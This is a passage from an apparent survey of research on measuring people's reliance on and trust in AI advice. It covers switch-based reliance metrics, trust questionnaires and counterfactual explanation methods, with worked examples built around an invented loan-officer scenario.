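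Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR shows whether people switch more often to right advice than to wrong advice, since the two are equal for someone who switches at random. In the loan example, officers with display A switch to right advice 50 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 38 per cent of the time. With display B, the rates are 83 and 88 per cent. B's RAIR is therefore high because officers usually switch whether the AI is right or wrong, and they do so slightly more often when it is wrong.

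*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar effect among people who judged used-car prices. The AI assessed each car from photographs and from its specifications, and some participants could see both assessments. These participants followed the AI's overall advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75 per cent of the time either way. Following such advice more often leads to more right decisions, even if people get no better at spotting errors. The researchers could see this only because they counted separately how often people followed right and wrong advice.

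### What RAIR and RSR require

Both measures require a first answer, and the experiments on deciding first showed that asking for one can change how people use the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people in their study clung to their first answers and that this lowered RAIR. They describe the measures as an approximation of how people behave outside the experiment.

The fractions are also based on few cases per person. Suppose each officer in the loan example judged only ten applications, with wrong advice on three. Officers' first answers are right on 16 of the AI's 30 mistakes, so if the cases are independent, about one officer in ten would have no case with a right first answer and wrong advice, and RSR could not be calculated for them.

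Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although their AI was 86 per cent accurate. This gives more cases for measuring RSR, but participants see the AI fail far more often than it normally would.

If a display teaches people the task, their first answers improve during the experiment, and only the harder cases remain in the denominator of RAIR. The display could therefore lower their RAIR even though it made them better at the task. Researchers can check for this by also reporting the accuracy of first answers.

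### Measuring reliance without a first answer

People at work often see the advice together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, developed measures for this one-step situation when there are two options. They start from adherence, the share of advice that people follow, which is the same as the agreement fraction. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, people can reach a final accuracy of 70 per cent with any adherence from 40 to 100 per cent.

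Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy and under-reliance as adherence below it. They reason that a user can get every decision right only by following the same share of advice as is correct. This is a poor target for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, by their formula such a person would be right 58 per cent of the time when following 70 per cent of the advice, and 70 per cent of the time when following all of it. Following all of the advice would be the better policy, but their definition labels it over-reliance.

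Their second measure, *Q*, does more to show whether people follow the right advice. For a given adherence, *Q* is 0 at the lowest possible accuracy and 1 at the highest. With display A's adherence of 78 per cent, final accuracy must lie between 48 and 92 per cent, so

*Q* = (68 − 48) / (92 − 48) = 0.45

With display B, adherence of 94 per cent limits the range to 64 to 76 per cent, and *Q* is 0.33. At both levels of adherence, someone who followed advice at random would score 0.30 on average, so officers with display A do somewhat better than chance and those with display B do barely better. However, *Q* includes the shared answers, which are right more often than the AI's advice in general, so part of a user's score reflects knowledge of the task rather than a response to the advice.

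Chance can also make people look better than the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows its advice on seven cases chosen at random and overrides it on the other three will beat it 18.3 per cent of the time. In a study by He and colleagues, each participant had ten loan applications and an AI with the same accuracy, so a fair number of participants could outperform the AI without any skill at judging its advice.

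### Numerical estimates

Some advice is a number, such as how much a bank can safely lend. A user can then move part of the way towards it, and a count of switches no longer makes sense. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If an officer first estimates 10,000, the AI advises 14,000 and the officer settles on 11,000, the weight is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it. The formula does not involve the right answer, so the weight does not show whether relying on the advice was wise. A group average can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 may come from people who all move halfway to the AI's estimate or from a group in which half copy the advice and half ignore it.

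The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the officer starts at 13,900 and ends at 14,300, the weight is 400 / 100 = 4. Ending at 13,700 would give −2. Both changes are small and may have nothing to do with the AI, but a few such weights can dominate an average. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers can drop these cases or cut the values off at 0 and 1, but then the result depends partly on the rule they chose. Choi and colleagues avoided the problem in their pension experiment by dividing by the fixed distance between two recommendations.

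### Delegation

A user can also rely on an AI by letting it decide. In a delegation task, the user sees the case but not the AI's answer, and chooses whether to decide the case or hand it to the AI. The basic measure is the share of cases handed over. Coincidental agreement cannot inflate this share, because the user has no answer to agree with.

To judge whether users delegated the right cases, researchers also need to know how users would have done on those cases themselves. They can ask users to answer every case, including the ones they delegate. Suppose the officers from the example, who are right on 62 applications alone, delegate 40 of the 100. If the AI is right on 32 of those and the officers would have been right on 20, delegation adds 12 right decisions and brings the total to 74. If they had chosen the 40 at random, the delegation rate would be the same, but they could expect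 only about 65 right decisions.

Explanations of single pieces of advice are hard to test in delegation experiments because such explanations reveal the advice. An officer who reads that a higher income would have changed the advice to "approve" already knows that the advice is "reject". Delegation experiments are therefore better suited to testing general information about the AI, such as its accuracy on different kinds of case. To test a counterfactual or contrastive explanation, researchers would have to show the advice before users chose whether to delegate, and users would then be choosing between two known answers.

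### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases a different approach on that choice between two known answers. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers who count how often people follow wrong advice conclude that they follow it too much. The same contradiction appears in the loan example, where officers with either display would do better by always following the AI, yet have over-reliance rates of 67 and 93 per cent.

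Guo and colleagues avoid judging a decision by how it turned out. If everything known about a case makes the AI 90 per cent likely to be right, following it is sensible even on the occasion when it proves wrong. They compare users with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the better one. Five quantities describe the comparison:

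- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the AI or always using the human, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score from choosing case by case.
- *γ*, the reliance level, is the share of disagreements in which a decision-maker takes the AI's answer.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score a rational decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the actual users.
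- *B* is the users' actual score.

The gap between the benchmark and the users then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the files show that 20 of the loan officers' 40 disagreements with the AI involve salaried employees and 20 involve self-employed applicants. The AI is right on 16 of the 20 applications from employees but on only 8 of the 20 from the self-employed. The rational decision-maker follows the AI for employees, keeps the officers' answers for the self-employed and gets 28 of the 40 right. Adding the 46 applications that the officers and the AI both get right makes *R* 74. *R*₀ is 70, the AI's score alone.

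| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level *γ* (the best is 0.50) | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Best score at that level, *R*ᵐ | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Actual score, *B* | 68 | 68 |
| Reliance loss | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The losses add up to 1.5 for each display, so the officers fall short of the benchmark by one and a half times the gain available over the AI alone. Officers with display A rely on the AI slightly too little, despite an over-reliance rate of 67 per cent. They need to know which applicants the AI judges well, and a warning to trust it less would not help them. Officers with display B rely on the AI too much, and lowering their reliance level could recover nearly half of their loss.

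These verdicts depend on how well the files can be used to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. If they were no help at all, the AI would have a 60 per cent chance of being right in every disagreement. The rational decision-maker would then always follow it, and the officers would be relying on it too little with both displays. The benchmark would also equal the baseline, so the denominator of both losses would be zero.

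In real experiments, each case may be unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the benchmark by treating the collected data as the whole truth, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker know the outcome of each unique case. In the loan example, this would raise the benchmark from 74 to 86. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the estimates on data they held back. Their main analyses use the upper limit, and they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

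An explanation does not raise the benchmark, because someone who already understands the case and the advice perfectly would learn nothing from it. At most, it can help real users make decisions closer to that person's.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also using people's answers, so the study could hardly have found complementary performance with any display. In another, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school entrance test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than was best, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the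 wrong questions.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who decided before seeing the AI's advice relied on it at closer to the best level, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues found much the same in data from an image-classification study, where deciding first brought adherence closer to the AI's accuracy, but final accuracy fell. This may help explain why experiments have produced conflicting results on whether deciding first is a safeguard, since it can bring overall reliance closer to the right level while making people worse at choosing when to rely on the AI.

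The framework covers only a choice between the human's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between. Discrimination loss can also arise because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves. The measure does not separate these two causes, and a bank would need different remedies for each.

### How far researchers agree on the measures

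Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found little consensus on how to measure reliance. Ten experiments use only the advice and the final answer, as the over-reliance and under-reliance rates in this section do. Another ten also use the first answer, following Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which takes all eight combinations of right and wrong first answer, advice and final answer, and classifies each by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

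The labels also conflict. When a user switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance", although it is not over-reliance in the usual sense.

Papers that use the same name for a measure may use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as changes from a right answer to wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For display A, that is 6 of 40, or 15 per cent. Dividing the same changes by the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice gives 6 of 16, or 38 per cent. The rate used in this section is 67 per cent for the same decisions. A reader who saw these three figures in three papers could mistake the gap for a large difference between displays, even though the officers had behaved identically.

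Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, so in several of them a display that made people reject all advice could look like a success. Ten report RAIR, nine report RSR, and eight each report the agreement and switch fractions. Only one uses the weight of advice. The reviewers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts probably overstate how well studies in the field measure reliance.

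Raees and Papangelis also tally the effects of the interventions in these studies, which include explanations and designs that make people think first. Seven studies found an improvement in appropriate reliance, five found harm and six found no clear effect. The tally cannot show which interventions work because the studies measured reliance so differently. Two studies could report opposite effects because their displays differed, or because one measured RAIR and the other over-reliance.

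## Measuring trust and whether it is appropriate

People's decisions show how they used the AI's advice, but not what they think of the AI. To learn that, researchers usually give them a trust questionnaire, a list of statements such as "I am confident in the AI". Participants rate their agreement with each one, for example from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. Using several statements limits the effect of one misread item and lets researchers check whether the answers are correlated, usually with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. A high alpha means that the statements measure something in common, though that may not be trust.

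### The main questionnaires

According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for people who work with automation. Seven of its twelve items express trust, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust. *Towards a Novel Measure of User Trust in XAI Systems* (2024) lists the qualities the questionnaire covers as fidelity, loyalty, reliability, security, integrity and familiarity. Some of these qualities apply better to people than to AI models.

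Researchers often reword such items, and small changes can alter what they measure. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used a German scale with similar trust and distrust items, but asked about "the explanation" instead of the system. Someone who finds an explanation trustworthy may still think the AI performs poorly, so these scores are weak evidence of trust in the advice.

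Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 items in six subscales, which researchers can score separately:

- the system's reliability and competence;
- how well the user understands and can predict it;
- the user's familiarity with similar systems;
- the intentions of its developers;
- the user's general propensity to trust automation;
- trust in the system itself, with only two items.

Separate scores are useful for comparing displays. A counterfactual explanation might make a loan officer feel that they understand the system better without making them trust it more, and a single total would hide that difference.

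*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reviewed earlier trust scales and found many of them unsuitable for explainable AI. Most concerned trust between people, and one included an item on whether a robot acts as part of a team. The paper's own scale mainly measures whether users find the system reliable, predictable and efficient. It is meant for users who have considerable experience with the system, which participants in most experiments lack. For example, a loan officer who has used an AI for only ten applications has little basis for calling it predictable.

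### Whether trust and distrust are one dimension

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. On that view, researchers can reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve items. Other researchers score trust and distrust separately.

Scharowski and colleagues tested both versions with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing chatbot, for instance, stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

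The questionnaire easily distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 out of 7 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed. But a one-dimensional model fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.157 on a common measure of misfit, where values below 0.06 count as good. A two-dimensional model scored 0.103, which still misses that target, though it met the targets on two other measures. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so many people's distrust was not simply the reverse of their trust.

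Combining trust and distrust scores can hide important differences between users. A new loan officer with no opinion of the AI might score 2 on both trust and distrust. A colleague who has learned that the AI judges salaried employees well and the self-employed badly might score 6 on both. With the distrust items reversed, their combined scores are 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale, even though the colleague may have very good judgment about when to use the AI.

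Scharowski and colleagues concede that the second dimension may come from the wording, because all the distrust items are negative and some people misread negative statements or agree with everything. However, they also found that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. This difference suggests that trust and distrust are separate, but it could also arise because positive feelings go with positively worded items. Researchers lose nothing by reporting separate trust and distrust scores, even if the wording does explain the second dimension.

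The validation is narrower than its sample size suggests. Participants watched recordings and made no decisions, and the failures were obvious. A scale that can distinguish a competent chatbot from an absurd one may not distinguish an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent.

### Why a higher score can be bad news

Miller (2022) observes in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that most studies count an increase in trust as a success. He objects that researchers usually cannot tell whether participants should trust the model. If the model is poor, a good explanation ought to lower trust.

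Suppose an AI that advises on loans is right 70 per cent of the time. Officers who see only its advice rate their trust at 3.2 out of 5 and estimate that it is right 72 per cent of the time. Officers with a new display rate their trust at 3.9 and estimate 90 per cent. The second group trusts the AI more, but overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points instead of 2. An officer in that group who would be right on 80 per cent of applications alone might therefore leave the decisions to the AI, and would then be right on only 70 per cent.

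The same rise in trust could have been an improvement. If the officers without the display had estimated accuracy at 50 per cent and those with it at 68 per cent, the display would have corrected an underestimate. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these cases, because no score corresponds to an accuracy of 70 per cent.

### Tests of appropriate trust

One way to test whether trust is appropriate is to vary a system's reliability and see whether trust changes with it. Newen and colleagues gave 196 people the accuracy figures of two image classifiers. The first was right 99 per cent of the time in one test but only 80 per cent in a second, which suggested that it had memorised its training examples. The second scored 95 and 90 per cent. Participants correctly rated the second as more trustworthy. But this is a weak standard, since people can rank two systems correctly and still trust both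 far too much.

This test also works for displays if each display is paired with both a good and a poor AI. Suppose officers who see only the advice rate their trust in the poor AI at 3.0 and the good one at 3.6, while officers who also see a dashboard rate them at 3.8 and 3.9. The dashboard has raised trust in both systems and made it less sensitive to their quality. An experiment with only the good AI would not have revealed the drop in sensitivity.

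Another test is to ask people how often the AI is right and compare their estimates with its actual accuracy. Both are percentages, so researchers can see the size and direction of the error. They need to calculate the error for each person. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and half the participants estimate 50 per cent and the other half 90, the average estimate is correct although everyone is wrong by 20 points.

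Researchers also have to choose whether to compare participants' estimates with the AI's overall accuracy or with its accuracy on the cases shown. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time overall may be right on nine of the ten cases a participant sees. A participant who then estimates its accuracy at 90 per cent has judged the evidence sensibly.

Neither test shows whether people know which advice to trust. To measure this, researchers can collect a trust rating for each case and compare the average for right advice with the average for wrong advice. If a display raises these averages from 72 and 60 to 85 and 84, it has made people more trusting but nearly unable to tell right advice from wrong. The gap between the averages also depends on how well people know the task, so it is best to compare displays on the same cases.

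### An experiment on revealing the model's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with actual performance in a preregistered study. In the United Kingdom, 418 participants assessed an AI that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 images, they saw a cancer score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a bonus. Participants also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task.

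At the start, one of the five groups saw no example predictions. Another saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the patch of skin was the same. Ventura and colleagues expected this group to have the best-calibrated trust.

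The study provides little evidence that warning people about the AI's limitations changed their trust. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups on the questionnaire. The case ratings did differ, with average trust of about 73 among people who knew about the limitations and 67 in the group without examples. But the people who received the warning had also seen examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.42).

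Whether the warning improved calibration depended on how performance was defined. Ventura and colleagues used six benchmarks, including overall accuracy and the share of actual cancers that the AI detected. On three of these benchmarks, the gap between trust ratings and performance differed significantly between the limitations group and the group without examples.

The 15 images came in five sets, and the AI performed better on some sets than others. The set a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between their trust ratings and the AI's performance, while the information given at the start explained about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the way the gap is calculated could produce much of this result. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, the gap would still be larger for a set where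 the AI was right half the time than for one where it was right 70 per cent of the time. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.

Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve with experience but found no sign that it did. However, their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results, and participants had little to learn from because they never saw the correct diagnoses.

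The study also casts doubt on what trust ratings measure, because they correlated at 0.93 with ratings of trustworthiness and at 0.87 with estimated accuracy. If people treat these as nearly the same question, researchers may as well ask them to estimate accuracy, since those estimates can be checked against the actual accuracy.

### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and behaviour in a fact-checking task. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty, and the control group read a sentence that only restated the verdict and certainty. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used as evidence. For each claim, participants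 chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. Afterwards they completed a ten-item trust questionnaire.

People with higher trust scores followed the AI's verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more trusting of two people picked at random has about a 64 per cent chance of following the AI more often, compared with 50 per cent if the two measures were unrelated.

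Directly after this result, the paper reports negative correlations between trust and agreement within every group: −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The overall figure and the group figures cannot both be right. An overall correlation can have the opposite sign to the group correlations when groups with higher average trust also follow the AI much more often, but these groups barely differed. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict 52, 58 and 54 per cent of the time. Based on the paper's own significance tests, the differences between groups could move the overall correlation by only about 0.01.

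The negative group figures average −0.29, which is exactly the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence documents. The most likely explanation is that these figures describe evidence use and were put in the wrong place, but this is a guess. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, repeats the conflicting figures without explaining them. The 0.425 figure is more credible because it agrees with the regression results beside it, but it remains provisional until the researchers correct or confirm the numbers.

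Even if the 0.425 figure is right, it may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour. Several items measure willingness to rely on the AI, such as whether people would feel comfortable acting on its information or would use it without hesitation, and Sun calls the score "subjective reliance". Participants also answered after making their decisions, so some may have judged how much they trusted the AI by how often they had just followed it. To test properly whether trust predicts behaviour, researchers would have to measure trust before participants make their decisions.

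Warren and colleagues also found that people with more trust relied more on the AI's explanations (0.26) and less on the evidence documents, which could expose a wrong verdict. Trust may lead people to check less, or people who check may find mistakes and lose trust.

### Whether reliance can stand in for trust

Some researchers measure trust through reliance instead of questionnaires. They call this "demonstrated trust", as opposed to the "perceived trust" that people report. Miller criticises the field for measuring mostly perceived trust and recommends measuring both. The argument for measuring behaviour is that relying on a system has consequences. A loan officer can tick "I trust the system" without risking anything, but following its advice puts money at risk. Behaviour also reveals attitudes that people do not notice in themselves or would rather not admit.

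*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that conflating trust with reliance leaves readers unsure which one a study investigated. Scharowski and colleagues hold that a study of behaviour alone does not measure trust. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. People can follow advice without trusting the system, whether from habit, because they are in a hurry, or because they have no better source. Warren and colleagues add that some may follow it to avoid responsibility for the decision.

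If a bank started to require a written justification whenever an officer overrides the AI, officers would probably follow its advice more often, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would wrongly report that trust had risen. The researcher could also underestimate trust if officers trusted the AI but the bank made them check every case.

The critics have the better argument about the word "trust", because the same behaviour can have several causes and trust is only one of them. Accurate information about the AI's errors could help officers who accept wrong advice because they overestimate the AI, but it will change little for those who accept it because they have two minutes per application and need more time. Behaviour is still the better measure of whether a display improves decisions, since a wrong loan decision costs the bank the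 same whatever the officer thought of the AI.

Many experiments give participants little reason to trust in this sense. Someone who earns a flat fee for judging invented loan applications loses nothing when the AI is wrong, so neither their questionnaire answers nor their decisions involve the risk that the definition requires. Paying participants for correct decisions adds some of that risk.

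## Counterfactual displays

A program can tell a loan officer that the AI's advice would have changed if the applicant's income had been 400 higher. It finds that figure by altering the application and checking the AI's advice each time, until a version close to the original gets different advice.

### The search for a nearby case

Suppose the AI in the invented loan case scores every application from 0 to 1 and advises approval at 0.50 or above. The applicant, who earns 2,600 a month and wants to borrow 15,000, scores 0.42. Each extra 100 of monthly income adds 0.02 to the score, and so does each 1,000 taken off the loan. Either a monthly income of 3,000 or a loan of 11,000 would bring the score to 0.50.

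Wachter and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, write as

minimise over *x*′, maximise over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the real application and *x*′ is an altered version.
- *f*(*x*′) is the AI's score for the altered version.
- *y*′ is the score the program aims for, here 0.50.
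- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two applications.
- *λ* sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance.

If *λ* is too small, the program keeps the distance small but misses the target. With the distances used below, a *λ* of 100 gives an income of 2,844 and a score of 0.47, which is still a rejection. A *λ* of 1,000 gives an income of 2,984 and a score of 0.497. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time until the score is close enough to the target, as *FACE* (2019) describes.

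Distance needs a definition, because income and loan size have different scales. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical applicant is from the median, and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 800 for income and 5,000 for loan size, raising the income by 400 is a distance of 0.5 (400 divided by 800) and cutting the loan by 4,000 is a distance of 0.8. The officer sees the income change because its distance is smaller. At a bank where incomes vary less, with a MAD of 400, the income change would have a distance of 1.0 and the officer would see the loan change instead, even though the applicant and the AI are the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a key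 difficulty, since features rarely have directly comparable scales.

Other definitions of distance produce different explanations. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists several that researchers have used, including straight-line distance. *GeCo* (2021) combines the total change, the largest single change and the number of features changed, which favours explanations that alter only one or two features.

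Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, because a search from one point can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Their method follows the slope of the AI's output, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes. Designers need another search method for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because its output changes in steps.

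### Constraints, sets and intervals

The nearest altered case may be implausible, such as a 20-year-old who has repaid fifteen loans. Designers can prevent this by keeping values within realistic limits. *FACE* also requires the counterfactual to lie in a region with many real cases, so that the altered applicant resembles people the bank has seen, and to be reachable from the original through other such regions.

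Another common constraint makes the counterfactual actionable by fixing features that the applicant cannot change, such as age. This is sensible for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it can mislead a loan officer. If the AI rejected an application mainly because of the applicant's age, a counterfactual that keeps age fixed would not reveal that reason.

To show several ways to change the advice, designers can use DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan that searches for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *c*ₖ together. It minimises

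(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*′) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ det(*K*)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired output. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) notes that DiCE uses a hinge loss here. This loss stops penalising a counterfactual once it is far enough across the decision boundary. The second term, weighted by *λ*₁, penalises distance from the real case, and the third, weighted by *λ*₂, rewards diversity. *K* is a matrix with the entry 1 / (1 + *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)) for each pair of counterfactuals, and its determinant, det(*K*), is larger when the counterfactuals differ more from each other.

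For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1 / (1 + *d*)², where *d* is the distance between them. Incomes of 3,000 and 3,040 are only 0.05 apart, which gives 0.09. An income of 3,000 and a loan of 11,000 are 1.3 apart, which gives 0.81, so DiCE would tend to prefer that pair. A display with three counterfactuals might look like this:

| | Application | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
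|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,600 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 2,800 |
| Loan | 15,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| Advice | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The officer can see from the table that income and loan size can make up for each other, which a single counterfactual would not show. But making the alternatives more diverse also makes them less similar to the real applicant, so some may differ greatly from the actual case.

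An interval counterfactual gives a range of values instead of a single one. For example, it might show that the AI would approve an application with any income from 3,000 to 3,600 and any loan from 12,000 to 15,000. The AI has to approve every combination within these ranges, including the least favourable, an income of 3,000 with a loan of 15,000. If the loan range went up to 17,000, the income range would have to start at 3,200. The officer can see from an interval that the AI would also approve higher incomes, but would have to assume this with a point counterfactual.

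### Why designers expect an effect on reliance

The size of the change in a counterfactual shows how close a case is to the decision boundary, where the advice switches. An officer who reads that a difference of 400 a month would turn a rejection into an approval may consider the case borderline and check it again. If the figure were 4,000, the officer might accept the advice more readily. Distance from the boundary is only a rough guide to whether the advice is right, because an AI that doesn't account for something important can be wrong even about a case far from the boundary.

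Designers also hope that a counterfactual will make people test the AI's logic. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew expected people to review advice more critically if they had to think about what would change it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite some psychological support for this from eye-tracking research. People who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several, which suggests that they were considering more than one possibility. This takes effort, and people who do not make the effort may gain nothing from the display.

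Researchers have disagreed about whether counterfactuals should increase or reduce reliance. Lee and Chew expected them to reduce over-reliance, but other teams expected them to increase reliance and counted that as a success. Warren, Keane and Byrne cite a review which found that only 21 per cent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

### Points and intervals in house-price estimates

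*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of point and interval counterfactuals. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which saw the AI's predictions with either no explanation, feature-importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. All four groups completed the same three blocks of tasks. The abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that each person saw every kind of explanation, but the description of the method shows that each person saw at most one.

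In the first block, participants saw ten features of a house, the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, if it had one. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was. The counterfactuals showed how the house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price 50,000 lower. Over 20 houses, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than the control group (p < 0.05). The errors of people with point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or feature importance (p = 0.163) did not differ significantly from the control group's.

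In the second block, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction for another 20 houses before seeing either. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. People who had seen intervals could use a prediction better when it was shown to them, but they showed no sign of having learned to anticipate the AI's predictions.

The third block measured reliance through delegation. For each of 30 houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it, without seeing the AI's answer or an explanation. Larger errors lowered their score and their chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals in the earlier blocks chose the AI significantly more often than the control group (p < 0.01), while the point and feature-importance groups did not.

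The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these houses. For these houses, all the groups chose the AI more than half the time, with no significant differences between them. Röber and colleagues conclude that hidden features cancel the effect of intervals, but they do not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between houses with and without hidden features.

The same problem affects Röber and colleagues' main conclusion, that intervals are clearly better than the other explanations. Only the interval group differed significantly from the control group, but the estimated effects in the first block were similar, at −0.164 for intervals and −0.123 for points. They acknowledge that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that intervals are better than no explanation, but little evidence that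 they are better than points.

The extra delegation probably led to more accurate prices. In every group, people tended to make larger errors when they estimated a price themselves than when they left it to the AI. Most participants were presumably not experts on Dutch houses, so delegating more cases was sensible.

The study cannot show whether the delegation was also appropriate, because the researchers did not ask people for their own estimates of the houses they delegated to the AI. Everyone also used the same AI, with the same accuracy. Interval counterfactuals might have raised delegation just as much if the AI had been inaccurate, and Röber and colleagues concede that only an experiment with varied accuracy could show whether the trust was warranted.

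The researchers kept each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status unchanged in the counterfactuals, so no counterfactual could show how location affected a prediction. A participant who suspected that the AI misjudged a neighbourhood could not have used either kind of counterfactual to check.

### Counterfactuals in loan decisions

Cau and Spano tested sets of counterfactuals on a task much closer to the loan officer's. Participants in the counterfactual group saw three alternatives from DiCE beside each application, with the changed values highlighted. Other groups saw similar past applications, feature-importance scores, a rule, the AI's advice alone, or no AI. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided eight more without feedback, and the AI was right on five of those.

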